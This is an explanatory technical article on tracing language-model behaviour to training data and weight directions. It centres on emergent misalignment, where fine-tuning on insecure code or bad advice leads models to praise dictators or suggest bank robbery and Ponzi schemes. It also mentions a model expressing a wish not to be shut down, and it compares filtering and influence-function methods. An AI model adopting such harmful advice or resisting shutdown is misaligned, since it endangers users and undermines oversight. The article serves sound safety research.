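# Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data and to directions in its weights

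## The two questions and how they are connected

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a model's behaviour. Researchers also study whether a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the trained model's weights, meaning a particular way of changing those numbers that strengthens or weakens the behaviour. They mostly study these two questions separately, but the questions are connected because a training example can affect a model only by changing its weights.

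### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights; GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion. Most of the weights are arranged in matrices, rectangular tables that multiply the vectors passing through the model. If all the weights are written as a single list θ, each setting of θ is a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. Distances and angles can be calculated there as they are in two dimensions.

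Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts an example. For an example z, consisting of a prompt and an answer, the usual loss ℓ(θ, z) is minus the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ, z) lists the slope of the loss in each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, therefore takes a small step the opposite way:

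$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The procedure then moves on to the next example.

Developers first train a model on a huge body of general text (pre-training), then continue training it on a smaller, chosen dataset (fine-tuning). The weight update from a stretch of training is the weights after it minus the weights before it. A weight direction is the direction of a vector in the same space, regardless of its length.

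Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, and much of the research discussed below uses a shortcut. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns as it is and add a product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, α is a constant, and the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B, which together form the LoRA adapter. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size used in GPT-3, a rank-4 adapter has about 98,000 trainable numbers instead of 151 million.

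A starts out random and B starts at zero, so their product is zero and fine-tuning begins exactly at the original model. While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero. The first step therefore changes only B, and it can move the full matrix only within the few dimensions that the random A spans. As a result, two runs on the same data with different random seeds (the numbers that fix random choices such as initial values and data order) set off in different directions. Doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged, so researchers should compare two adapters by their products, not their separate factors.

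### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved acceptably and fine-tuned them on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The requests did not ask for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the vulnerability. The fine-tuned models went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad yet uneven across questions.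 *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley and colleagues also trained on two control datasets, similar to the insecure-code dataset in size and kind but without the property under test. One contained secure code. The other kept the vulnerable code but changed the request, so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. Neither produced the broad effect to a comparable degree. The second control is more informative because its code is nearly the same, token for token, as the code in the insecure dataset. The vulnerabilities alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and the context in which the assistant supplies them must matter too.

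In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice also causes it. They tested health, law, car maintenance and several other fields, with 6,000 queries in each. Training on correct advice for the same queries did not cause the effect. When asked for quick ways to get money, GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

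The educational control is less dependable than the effect itself. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases and those trained on the educational version in 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the original result. This comes from one author and one model in which the effect is weak, so it hardly overturns the original finding. But researchers need to measure the contrast again in any model where their argument depends on it.

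Both questions arise from the breadth of the result. The 6,000 examples contain only code, so it is unclear which of them caused a remark about dictators, or how to decide. And if coding exercises change answers about money, politics and boredom together, an obvious guess is that they alter something all those answers depend on. This could be a single direction, but many small side effects of learning the coding task could also produce such a broad result.

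### What one training step does to a behaviour

To connect examples with behaviour one needs a behaviour measure f(θ), a number computed from the model that stands for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular harmful answer. If the weights change by a small vector δ, then f changes by approximately ∇f(θ) · δ. The dot denotes the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A training step on z has δ = −η∇ℓ(θ, z), and substituting this gives

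$$f(\theta') - f(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla f(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

People often get the sign wrong. A negative inner product means that training on z increases f. But if f is the log-probability of an answer, the loss on that answer is −f, so the sign reverses when the rule is stated in losses. Training on z then makes the answer more likely when the two loss gradients have a positive inner product. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the version with losses, where a positive score marks an example that reduced the loss under study.

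A toy model with two weights illustrates the identity. Let f be the product of the weights, and let the weights be (1, 3), so that f = 3 and ∇f = (3, 1). If example z has the loss gradient (−2, 1), the inner product is −5, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the predicted change in f is +0.05. The actual step changes the weights to (1.02, 2.99) and increases f by 0.0498, to 3.0498. With a learning rate of 1, the predicted change is +5 but the true change is only +3, because the slope of f changes along the way. Another example, with loss gradient (1, −3), has an inner product of zero. At the smaller learning rate, a step on this example moves the weights further than a step on z does but barely changes f.

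Real training steps seem to be small enough for the formula to be accurate, at least in small networks. Garima and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for a digit-recognition network with 240,000 weights and found a correlation of 0.978. In practice, the formula needs two adjustments. When a step averages over a batch of b examples, the change predicted for each one is divided by b. And most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient weight by weight, so the inner product should use the step Adam actually takes.

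The same identity also shows which weight changes affect the behaviour most. To first order, a step along ∇f increases f more than any other step of the same length, and a step perpendicular to ∇f leaves f unchanged. Any smooth measure has such a direction of steepest increase wherever its gradient is not zero, even the log-probability of an arbitrary word, so the existence of one for a behaviour is not much of a finding. Evidence is needed to establish whether the direction still increases f after the weights have moved some distance, whether separate training runs share it, and whether moving along it changes this behaviour more than it changes everything else.

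Over a whole run of plain gradient descent the steps simply add up. For any fixed direction v,

$$v \cdot (\theta_T - \theta_0) = -\sum_t \eta_t \, v \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t)$$

and here nothing is approximate. The distance that the model travelled along v is the sum of the pushes from the individual examples. A direction therefore supplies a way of scoring examples, and a set of examples supplies a candidate direction, namely the total update that it produced (a "task vector", in the usual term). What the sum leaves out is how later training would have reacted had one example been missing. Influence functions try to estimate that by correcting the inner product for the curvature of the loss.

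All these gradients depend a good deal on the model weights at which they are computed. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored Betley's insecure and secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradients of harmful answers. In a Mistral model already fine-tuned on insecure code, a randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In the same model before fine-tuning, the figure was 43.1%, below the 50% expected by chance. For Qwen, the figures were 60.4% after fine-tuning and 55.2% before.

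Nadaf found a faint signal at the first training step, measured as the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, a first Adam step on insecure code raised this measure more than a step on the educational version did, and the difference was about 7% of what the two steps had in common. However, a step on harmless chat data pointed further towards misaligned answers than the step on insecure code. Its cosine similarity with the gradient of the measure was 0.0233, compared with 0.0192 for insecure code (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A positive score alone is therefore weak evidence that an example has any special connection with a behaviour, and scores are informative only when compared with those of a control.

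### Resemblance, contribution and necessity

People who trace an output to training data may be making any of three claims, none of which implies another: that a training example resembles the behaviour, that it contributed to the behaviour, or that the behaviour would not occur without it.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates sources that support an output from sources that helped to produce it. A supporting source need not have been in the training data. For example, a web page can confirm a model's answer about the diameter of the moon even if the model never trained on that page. Checking whether a source resembles an output requires only the two texts, not access to the model's internals. But resemblance is almost no help in tracing emergent misalignment to its training data, because the vulnerable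 Python code a model trained on does not look like the praise for a dictator it later writes.

When the training text with the highest estimated influence on an output also resembles it, the resemblance may be in wording or in subject. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) gives the example of a model that expressed a wish not to be shut down. The training sequences with the highest estimated influence on a model with 810 million weights shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the output but were otherwise irrelevant. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top sequences dealt with survival and with humanlike emotions in AI.

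Contribution is a claim about cause, and it can be defined in more than one way. Garima and colleagues follow the actual training run and add up the effect of each example every time it was used. The leave-one-out effect compares two runs and is the change in the behaviour measure when one removes an example and retrains. The results can differ sharply. If a dataset contains ten near-copies of an example, each of them changes the weights, yet deleting any one probably changes nothing because the other nine remain. Garima and colleagues count this against the leave-one-out definition. It seems fairer to say that the two definitions measure different things, and that someone deciding what to delete needs the leave-one-out effect.

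Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, show that training examples can contribute to a behaviour even when almost none of them is individually necessary for it. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and got misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Then they removed a fifth of the data, retrained, and averaged over twelve runs for each condition. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. Removing the fifth they had scored as most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, so the examples clearly contribute unequally. But training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced about the same rate as the full set, so hardly any individual example can have been necessary. Preventing the misalignment would require removing the whole set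 or a very large part of it.

The same experiment shows that how much a training example contributes to the behaviour can differ from how harmful its text looks. Removing the fifth of the examples that WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate, although WildGuard's ranking did identify influential examples in some of the other tests.

The behaviour may also originate partly in data the model saw before fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces internal features linked to misalignment to pre-training text and finds recurring stories of villains and domination. Because the models' own pre-training data is undisclosed, the paper uses an open corpus as a substitute. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code amplifies something the model learned much earlier from other examples.

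### Weight directions and activation directions

"Direction" has two meanings in this literature. An activation direction is a vector in the space of one layer's activations, the intermediate results it outputs as text passes through the model. A weight direction is a vector in the space of all the model's weights. In Qwen2.5-14B, a layer's activation space has 5,120 dimensions, while weight space has about 14 billion. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay the same until someone trains or edits them.

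Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found an activation direction that they labelled a "toxic persona". Adding a multiple of this direction to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the activations of fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

An adapter of rank 1 shows how activation directions and weight directions are related. It changes a weight matrix by baᵀ, the product of a column vector b and a row vector aᵀ, so for an input x the layer's output changes by b(a · x). The vector b is an activation direction. The weight direction contains both b and a, where a determines which inputs cause b to be added and how strongly. Steering with b alone adds the same vector regardless of the input.

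A result about directions in a model's activations does not carry over to directions in its weights, or vice versa. Nadaf removed a set of directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients left the rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% with no removal. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments trained different sets of matrices, and because removing the directions from the activations also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

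## Choosing a measure of the behaviour

The one-step formula contains the gradient of a behaviour measure f, so researchers have to choose f before they can score any example, and the scores measure only an example's effect on f. Suppose f is the log-probability of one sentence that recommends robbing a bank. A high score means that training on the example made that sentence more likely. Researchers can't tell from the score whether the model became more harmful or only learned to write about banks.

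The mathematics requires only that the measure f change smoothly with the weights, so that it has a gradient. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the theory allows any such measure, but some work better in practice. It uses a form of the log-odds of the correct class for most classifiers and the plain training loss for GPT-2.

People studying emergent misalignment usually want to explain the share of a model's answers that are misaligned, but this share can't be used directly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why for a similar quantity, accuracy, meaning how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. Accuracy stays constant under most small changes to the weights and then jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. The measures below are smooth substitutes for such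 counts.

### The loss on one completion

The usual substitute for the behaviour is the loss on a single completion given its prompt, which measures how probable that exact string is. The loss on a 100-token answer has 100 terms, most of which reflect grammar, topic and format. If the harm lies in five of the tokens, a training example can get a high score by making the other 95 more likely.

Shared wording is the most common accident of this kind. Anthropic's researchers found in 2023 that token overlap was the best indicator of high influence in small models, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a similar result using a different estimation method.

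Larger models can also have this problem. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on extreme opinions and asked it how to take revenge. Its answer recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom-of-speech law. They then grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The groups with the most influence on the loss for this answer concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. The legal terms relate to the answer's mention of law, but the link to cooking is harder to explain, and none of the three groups has much to do with revenge.

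### The difference between two completions

A second completion can cancel much of what is irrelevant. Let y₁ be the harmful answer to a prompt x and y₀ a harmless answer that is otherwise as similar as possible, and take

$$f(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_0 \mid x)$$

Because differentiation is linear, an example's score for the contrast is its score for y₁ minus its score for y₀. Any words before the two answers diverge cancel exactly, because the model gives them the same probability in both. Later words cancel only in part, since they follow different text.

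A toy example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A user asks how to get money quickly. The harmful answer is "Go to the bank and rob it", and the harmless one is "Go to the bank and ask for a loan". The model has two weights. Raising the first makes practical instructions, especially about banks, more likely, and raising the second makes harmful advice more likely. Suppose the gradient of the log-probability is (4, 1) for the harmful answer and (4, −1) for the harmless one. The contrast, which is the harmful answer's log-probability minus the harmless answer's, then has the gradient (0, 2). A training example's score is the inner product of the measure's gradient and the gradient of the log-probability of the example's own answer. Training on an example with a positive score raises the measure.

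| Training answer | Its gradient | Score for the harmful answer alone | Score for the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to the bank and open a savings account" | (3, −1) | 11 | −2 |
| "Ignore the brake warning light" | (1, 3) | 7 | 6 |
| "Water the plants twice a week" | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |

The savings account example ranks first under the single completion and last under the contrast. Both rankings are correct, because training on this example makes the sentence about robbing a bank more likely and the sentence about a loan even more likely. But deleting the top-ranked example would remove harmless banking advice under the single completion and dangerous car advice under the contrast.

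Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, introduced the contrast for text generation because making a wrong output less likely does not make the right one more likely when many other outputs are possible. They planted errors in a news summarisation dataset, for instance by changing "England" to "China" in summaries of articles about England. Then they corrected the name in five of the trained model's own faulty summaries and searched for the planted examples.

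For the swap of London and Belfast, the full method of Ladhak and colleagues scored 96.4 on a scale where 100 means that every planted error ranks above everything else and a random order scores 0.6. Without the contrast, it scored 17.7. On all four swaps they tried, plain word search did better than TracIn, the gradient-tracing method of Garima Pruthi and colleagues. This was an easy case for a contrast because the corrected summary differed from the faulty one only in the kind of error that had been planted. Changing one word of a plan to rob a bank would not turn it into good advice, so a contrast between the plan and good advice would also include other differences.

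Any other difference between the two answers also affects the measure. If the harmful answer is a long plan and the harmless one is a short refusal, training examples that made the model wordier or less likely to refuse will get high scores, even if their content was harmless. The contrast also rises when the harmless answer becomes less likely and the probability of the harmful one stays the same. Researchers should therefore check the two log-probabilities separately before interpreting the difference.

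When there are many pairs, those on which the model already has a firm preference can outweigh the rest. Dai and colleagues address this by replacing the difference m with the loss −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and m is positive when the model prefers the right sentence. This weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m). A pair with m = 4 gets a weight of 0.018, while a pair with m = 0, where the model has no preference, gets 0.5, so the measure mostly reflects preferences that are still weak.

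### An average over many prompts

An emergent behaviour appears in answers to many questions, so it makes sense to average f, and therefore its gradient, over many prompts. This reduces the effect of wording specific to one prompt. If the toy case has nine more prompts, whose harmful answers do not mention banks and each have the gradient (0, 1), the mean gradient for the ten harmful answers is (0.4, 1). The savings account, brake light and plants then score 0.2, 3.4 and 0.4. This is the same order as the contrast gave, but it requires no harmless answers. Prompts with larger gradients count for more in this mean unless one first scales every gradient to the same length.

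Dai and colleagues combine the average with the contrast, using 307 to 462 sentence pairs for each grammatical rule. They excluded training sentences that contained the construction. The 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences overlapped in wording with the query pairs only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much as random sentences did.

Averaging over prompts cannot remove what they all have in common. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of the validation prompts for each of five benchmarks, changing the wording or layout but not the content. For each version, they selected the top 5% of a pool of instruction data with LESS, which compares gradients after Adam's rescaling. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one.

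The overlap averaged 48% for LLaMA-2-7B and 40% for Qwen3-4B. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion where only the wording of the instruction changed, it was 23% and 18%. At 23%, two selections share only about 37% of their members. Averaging over the prompts presumably fails here because every prompt in a version carries the same instruction. Using the gradients of a single middle layer, chosen because they were strong and stable under rewording, raised the average overlap to 56% and 47%. A simpler precaution is to vary the phrasing within the query set and check whether the top-ranked examples still rank highly after a rewording.

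### A judge's score

Often the only workable definition of a behaviour is that a judge, usually another language model, recognises it. The judge's score r(y) for an answer y is not a smooth function of the weights, because it depends on finished text. The expected score is smooth, though, since the weights determine how probable each answer is. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[ r(y) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

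and K sampled answers give an estimate of it:

$$q = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - \bar r) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

Here r̄ is the mean score of the K answers. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) give a procedure based on this in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution. The procedure is to sample several answers to each prompt, have a judge score them, and compute the gradient with the loss function of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares answers to the same prompt. Paulo and colleagues used this procedure for the retraining experiments on bad career advice, with ten answers to each of 44 questions.

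Subtracting the mean score makes the estimate a contrast between the model's own answers to a prompt. If two answers score 8 and 2, their weights are +3 and −3, and whatever their gradients share, such as the effect of writing in English or giving advice, cancels out. A prompt whose answers all get the same score therefore contributes nothing. With ten samples per prompt, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers will appear for only about one prompt in ten, so rare behaviours need many more samples.

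The measure also picks up the judge's own preferences and any feature that happens to accompany high scores in a small sample. Paulo and colleagues found that the scores of their judge, Qwen 3 32B, had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini. This suggests that the scores contain little noise, but two judges can share a bias. When Paulo and colleagues built the query from half of the evaluation questions and tested the retrained models on all of them, the filtering worked much as before, so the scores were not tied to the particular questions in the query.

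### Concept Influence

The measures so far all rest on the probability of text. Kowal and colleagues measure the behaviour inside the model instead, as the activation along a concept direction:

$$c_v(\theta) = v \cdot a(x; \theta)$$

The vector a(x; θ) contains the activations at a chosen layer while the model reads a test input x, and v is a direction in activation space that represents the concept. The direction v can be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the direction found by a linear classifier trained on activations, or a persona vector, which is the average activation over answers that show a trait minus the average over answers that do not.

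An ordinary influence function multiplies the gradient of the behaviour measure by the inverse of the Hessian H, which corrects for the curvature of the loss, and by the gradient of the training example. Concept Influence puts the gradient of c_v in the place of the query gradient:

$$I_v(z) = - \nabla_\theta c_v(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z)$$

Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in the ordinary formula but omit it from their own. With the sign in place, a positive score means that giving z more weight in training raises the activation. The score still depends on the test input, because the gradient depends on which text the model reads when the activation is measured. Activations at one layer do not depend on the weights of later layers, so c_v has no gradient with respect to those weights. If the Hessian is approximated layer by layer, the scores exclude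 any changes that training makes to those layers.

#### From Concept Influence to a filter on activations

Two much cheaper scores follow from this formula by a series of simplifications. Let J_x be the matrix of derivatives of the activations on x with respect to the weights, and J_z the same matrix for the training example. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇c_v = J_xᵀv and, for the weights up to the chosen layer, ∇ℓ = J_zᵀg. Replacing H with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring curvature, gives

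$$I_v(z) \approx - v^\top J_x J_z^\top g$$

The product J_xJ_zᵀ describes how a weight change made for z carries over to the activations on x. Replacing this with the identity as well leaves −v · g, which no longer involves the weight gradients or the test input. The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to reduce the loss on the training answer. As a stand-in for it, Kowal and colleagues take the activations on the training answer y minus those on the answer y′ that the model itself gives to the same prompt p:

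$$I_{\text{pd}}(z) = v \cdot \big[ a(p, y) - a(p, y') \big]$$

This is the projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 together with persona vectors. The vector filter, v · a(p, y), drops the second term, which saves the time needed to generate y′.

Kowal and colleagues call both scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence, which seems generous. The second replacement discards everything about how learning spreads from one input to another, and replacing a gradient with a difference of activations is plausible but has no bound on its error. It is safer to interpret the scores by what they compute. The vector filter measures how strongly a training answer expresses the concept. The projection difference measures how much more strongly it does so than the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning, which matters if the model already showed the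 trait.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |

These times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which both gradient methods need first, so the true gap is wider. At the same rates, the vector filter would take a little over an hour and a half to process 100,000 examples, and the ordinary influence function would take about 32 hours.

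#### The filtering experiments

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems. A judge scored the models from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. For the two gradient methods, the query was the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly, and using the top one or the top five made little difference. The researchers ranked the training examples with each of the four methods, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, and retrained the models.

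Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20% often made the model more "evil" than training on the full dataset did. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that the score rose from about 1% with all the data to about 10% with only the selected examples.

For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence performed best on all four datasets. The ranking of the methods was less consistent elsewhere. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice, possibly because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic. In Llama, the ordinary influence function did worse than the methods that use v, and the vector filter, which takes little compute, did well, although insecure code caused no misalignment in that model.

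The ordinary influence function in this comparison used only the loss on the harmful answers, without comparing it with the loss on harmless ones. The experiments therefore show that a concept direction often improves on the weakest of the measures described here. It remains open whether a concept direction also improves on a good contrast or on a judge's centred scores.

The methods that need little compute did well when the training data resembled the behaviour being tested, as bad medical advice and extreme opinions do. They did much worse on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples and the projection difference became less reliable than the ordinary influence function. One wrong solution in this data doubles a number that it should halve and concludes that a girl sold 144 clips instead of 72. Nothing in that text expresses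 malice, so its activations need not point along an "evil" direction, even if training on many such solutions makes the model more malicious. Only the gradient methods account for how training changes the weights, which matters most when the data resembles the behaviour so little.

With ordinary data, the scores that take little compute can be the better choice. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Training on the full English part raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same conversational ability with an "evil" score of 0.8.

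In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) had similar success with OLMo 2 7B, which complied with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as a word limit. The model had learned this from 378,341 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by comparing the difference in activations between the two answers with a direction computed from 150 prompts that showed the behaviour. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. The ranking cost about $30, while LESS cost $320 and a language-model judge cost $500, and both worked less well. Here too the data resembled the behaviour, since in some pairs the accepted answer complied with a harmful request that the rejected answer refused.

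#### Wording and chance in the concept direction

A concept direction v reduces the effect of shared wording but does not eliminate it, because researchers usually compute v from texts whose wording also affects it. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that word overlap affects activations throughout a model's layers, even in models trained to represent similarity of meaning. If all the "evil" answers used to compute v are written like a film villain's lines, v will partly be a direction for that style.

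One control is to shuffle the labels of those texts and compute v again. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) did this at five stages of OLMo 3's training and also tried random directions. Adding either kind of control direction to the activations hardly changed the trait, while the real persona vector had an effect 3 to 10 times larger. This supports using the vector to steer the model, but using it for attribution requires the same test on the rankings it produces, which Kowal and colleagues do not report.

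Rankings can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the measure of behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B a planted behaviour, so the training steps responsible were known. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without any behaviour measure, found the right ones at 4.2 to 4.5 times the rate of chance. On two of three random seeds, this matched or beat the best method that used a measure.

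## The influence function and how it is computed for large models

The one-step formula predicts what a single training step does to the behaviour measure f, but it leaves out how the rest of the training data limits the change. The influence function includes this effect by estimating where the weights would settle if one example counted for slightly more or less. Frank Hampel introduced it in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

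### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples. Change the weight of one example z in that average by a small amount ε, and let θ(ε) be the new minimum:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, z_i) + \varepsilon \, \ell(\theta, z)$$

Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N removes z. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so if J is the average loss,

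$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \, \nabla \ell(\theta(\varepsilon), z) = 0$$

This holds for every small ε, so its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 the derivative is

$$H \, \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(\theta^*, z) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta^*, z)$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*. The chain rule then gives the influence of z on f:

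$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(\theta^*, z)$$

Removing z changes f by about −I_f(z)/N, and this is the estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single minimum and that training reached it exactly. The loss must have second derivatives, and H must be invertible, so that the minimum moves smoothly as ε changes. The linear approximation given by the slope at ε = 0 must also stay accurate as far as ε = −1/N.

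Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) also use the minus sign in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. With it, a positive score means that more weight on z raises f. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) omit it in *Better Hessians Matter* because they measure the effect of removing z. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Under the Influence* and note that Koh and Liang's original formula has the opposite sign. The two conventions agree on which examples helped if f is a log-probability in the formula with the minus sign and a loss in the one without it, but confusing them reverses the ranking.

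### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its loss on a number x is (θ − x)². For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. The second derivative of the average loss is 2, and the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 2(4 − 10) = −12, so dθ/dε = −(−12)/2 = 6. The 10 has weight 1/4 in the average, so removing it means setting ε = −1/4, which gives a predicted shift in θ of −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

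The predicted shift is too small because it uses a curvature of 2, but removing the 10 reduces the curvature by a quarter. Dividing by the remaining 1.5 would give exactly −2. For each of the other numbers, the predicted shift is also three quarters of the true shift (+0.75 instead of +1 for removing the 1, for example), so the prediction still ranks the numbers correctly by their effect.

The error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 6,000 numbers, the predicted shift from removing one would be 5,999/6,000 of the true shift. Removing several examples at once increases the error. In the original small dataset, the predicted shift from removing both 3 and 10 is −1.25, the sum of the two separate predictions, but the true shift is −2.5.

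### Why curvature matters

In a model with several weights, the Hessian can also change the ranking. For example, a model might have two weights, the Hessian diag(100, 1) and a behaviour measure with gradient (1, 1). Examples A and B have log-probability gradients (10, 0) and (0, 2). These are the loss gradients with the sign reversed, so the minus sign in the formula disappears.

| Example | Gradient | Plain inner product | After dividing by curvature |
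|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 10/100 = 0.1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 2/1 = 2 |

A single step on A changes f five times as much as a step on B. But A changes the first weight, and the average loss rises a hundred times as steeply along that weight as along the second. Even a small change to the first weight makes the model much worse on the other examples, so the new minimum is close to the old one. Changing the second weight barely raises the loss on the other examples, so most of B's effect remains.

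Dividing by curvature also lowers the scores of near-copies. If ten nearly identical examples supply almost all the curvature in some direction, that curvature is about ten times what one of them would supply, so each copy gets about a tenth of the score it would get alone. The plain inner product gives each copy the full score.

The steep directions of a real model are combinations of many weights. We can write H as QΛQᵀ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix. The columns of Q are perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and the diagonal entries of Λ, called eigenvalues, are the curvatures along them. To multiply a gradient by H⁻¹, we express the gradient in these directions, divide each component by its eigenvalue, and convert the result back to the original coordinates.

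### Where neural networks break the assumptions

A large network usually has more weights than the data can determine, so many settings of the weights give the same lowest loss. The curvature is zero along the directions that connect these settings, so H has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. There the loss can curve downwards in some directions, so H can have negative eigenvalues. Dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the score.

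Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G is

$$G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^\top H_i^{\text{out}} J_i$$

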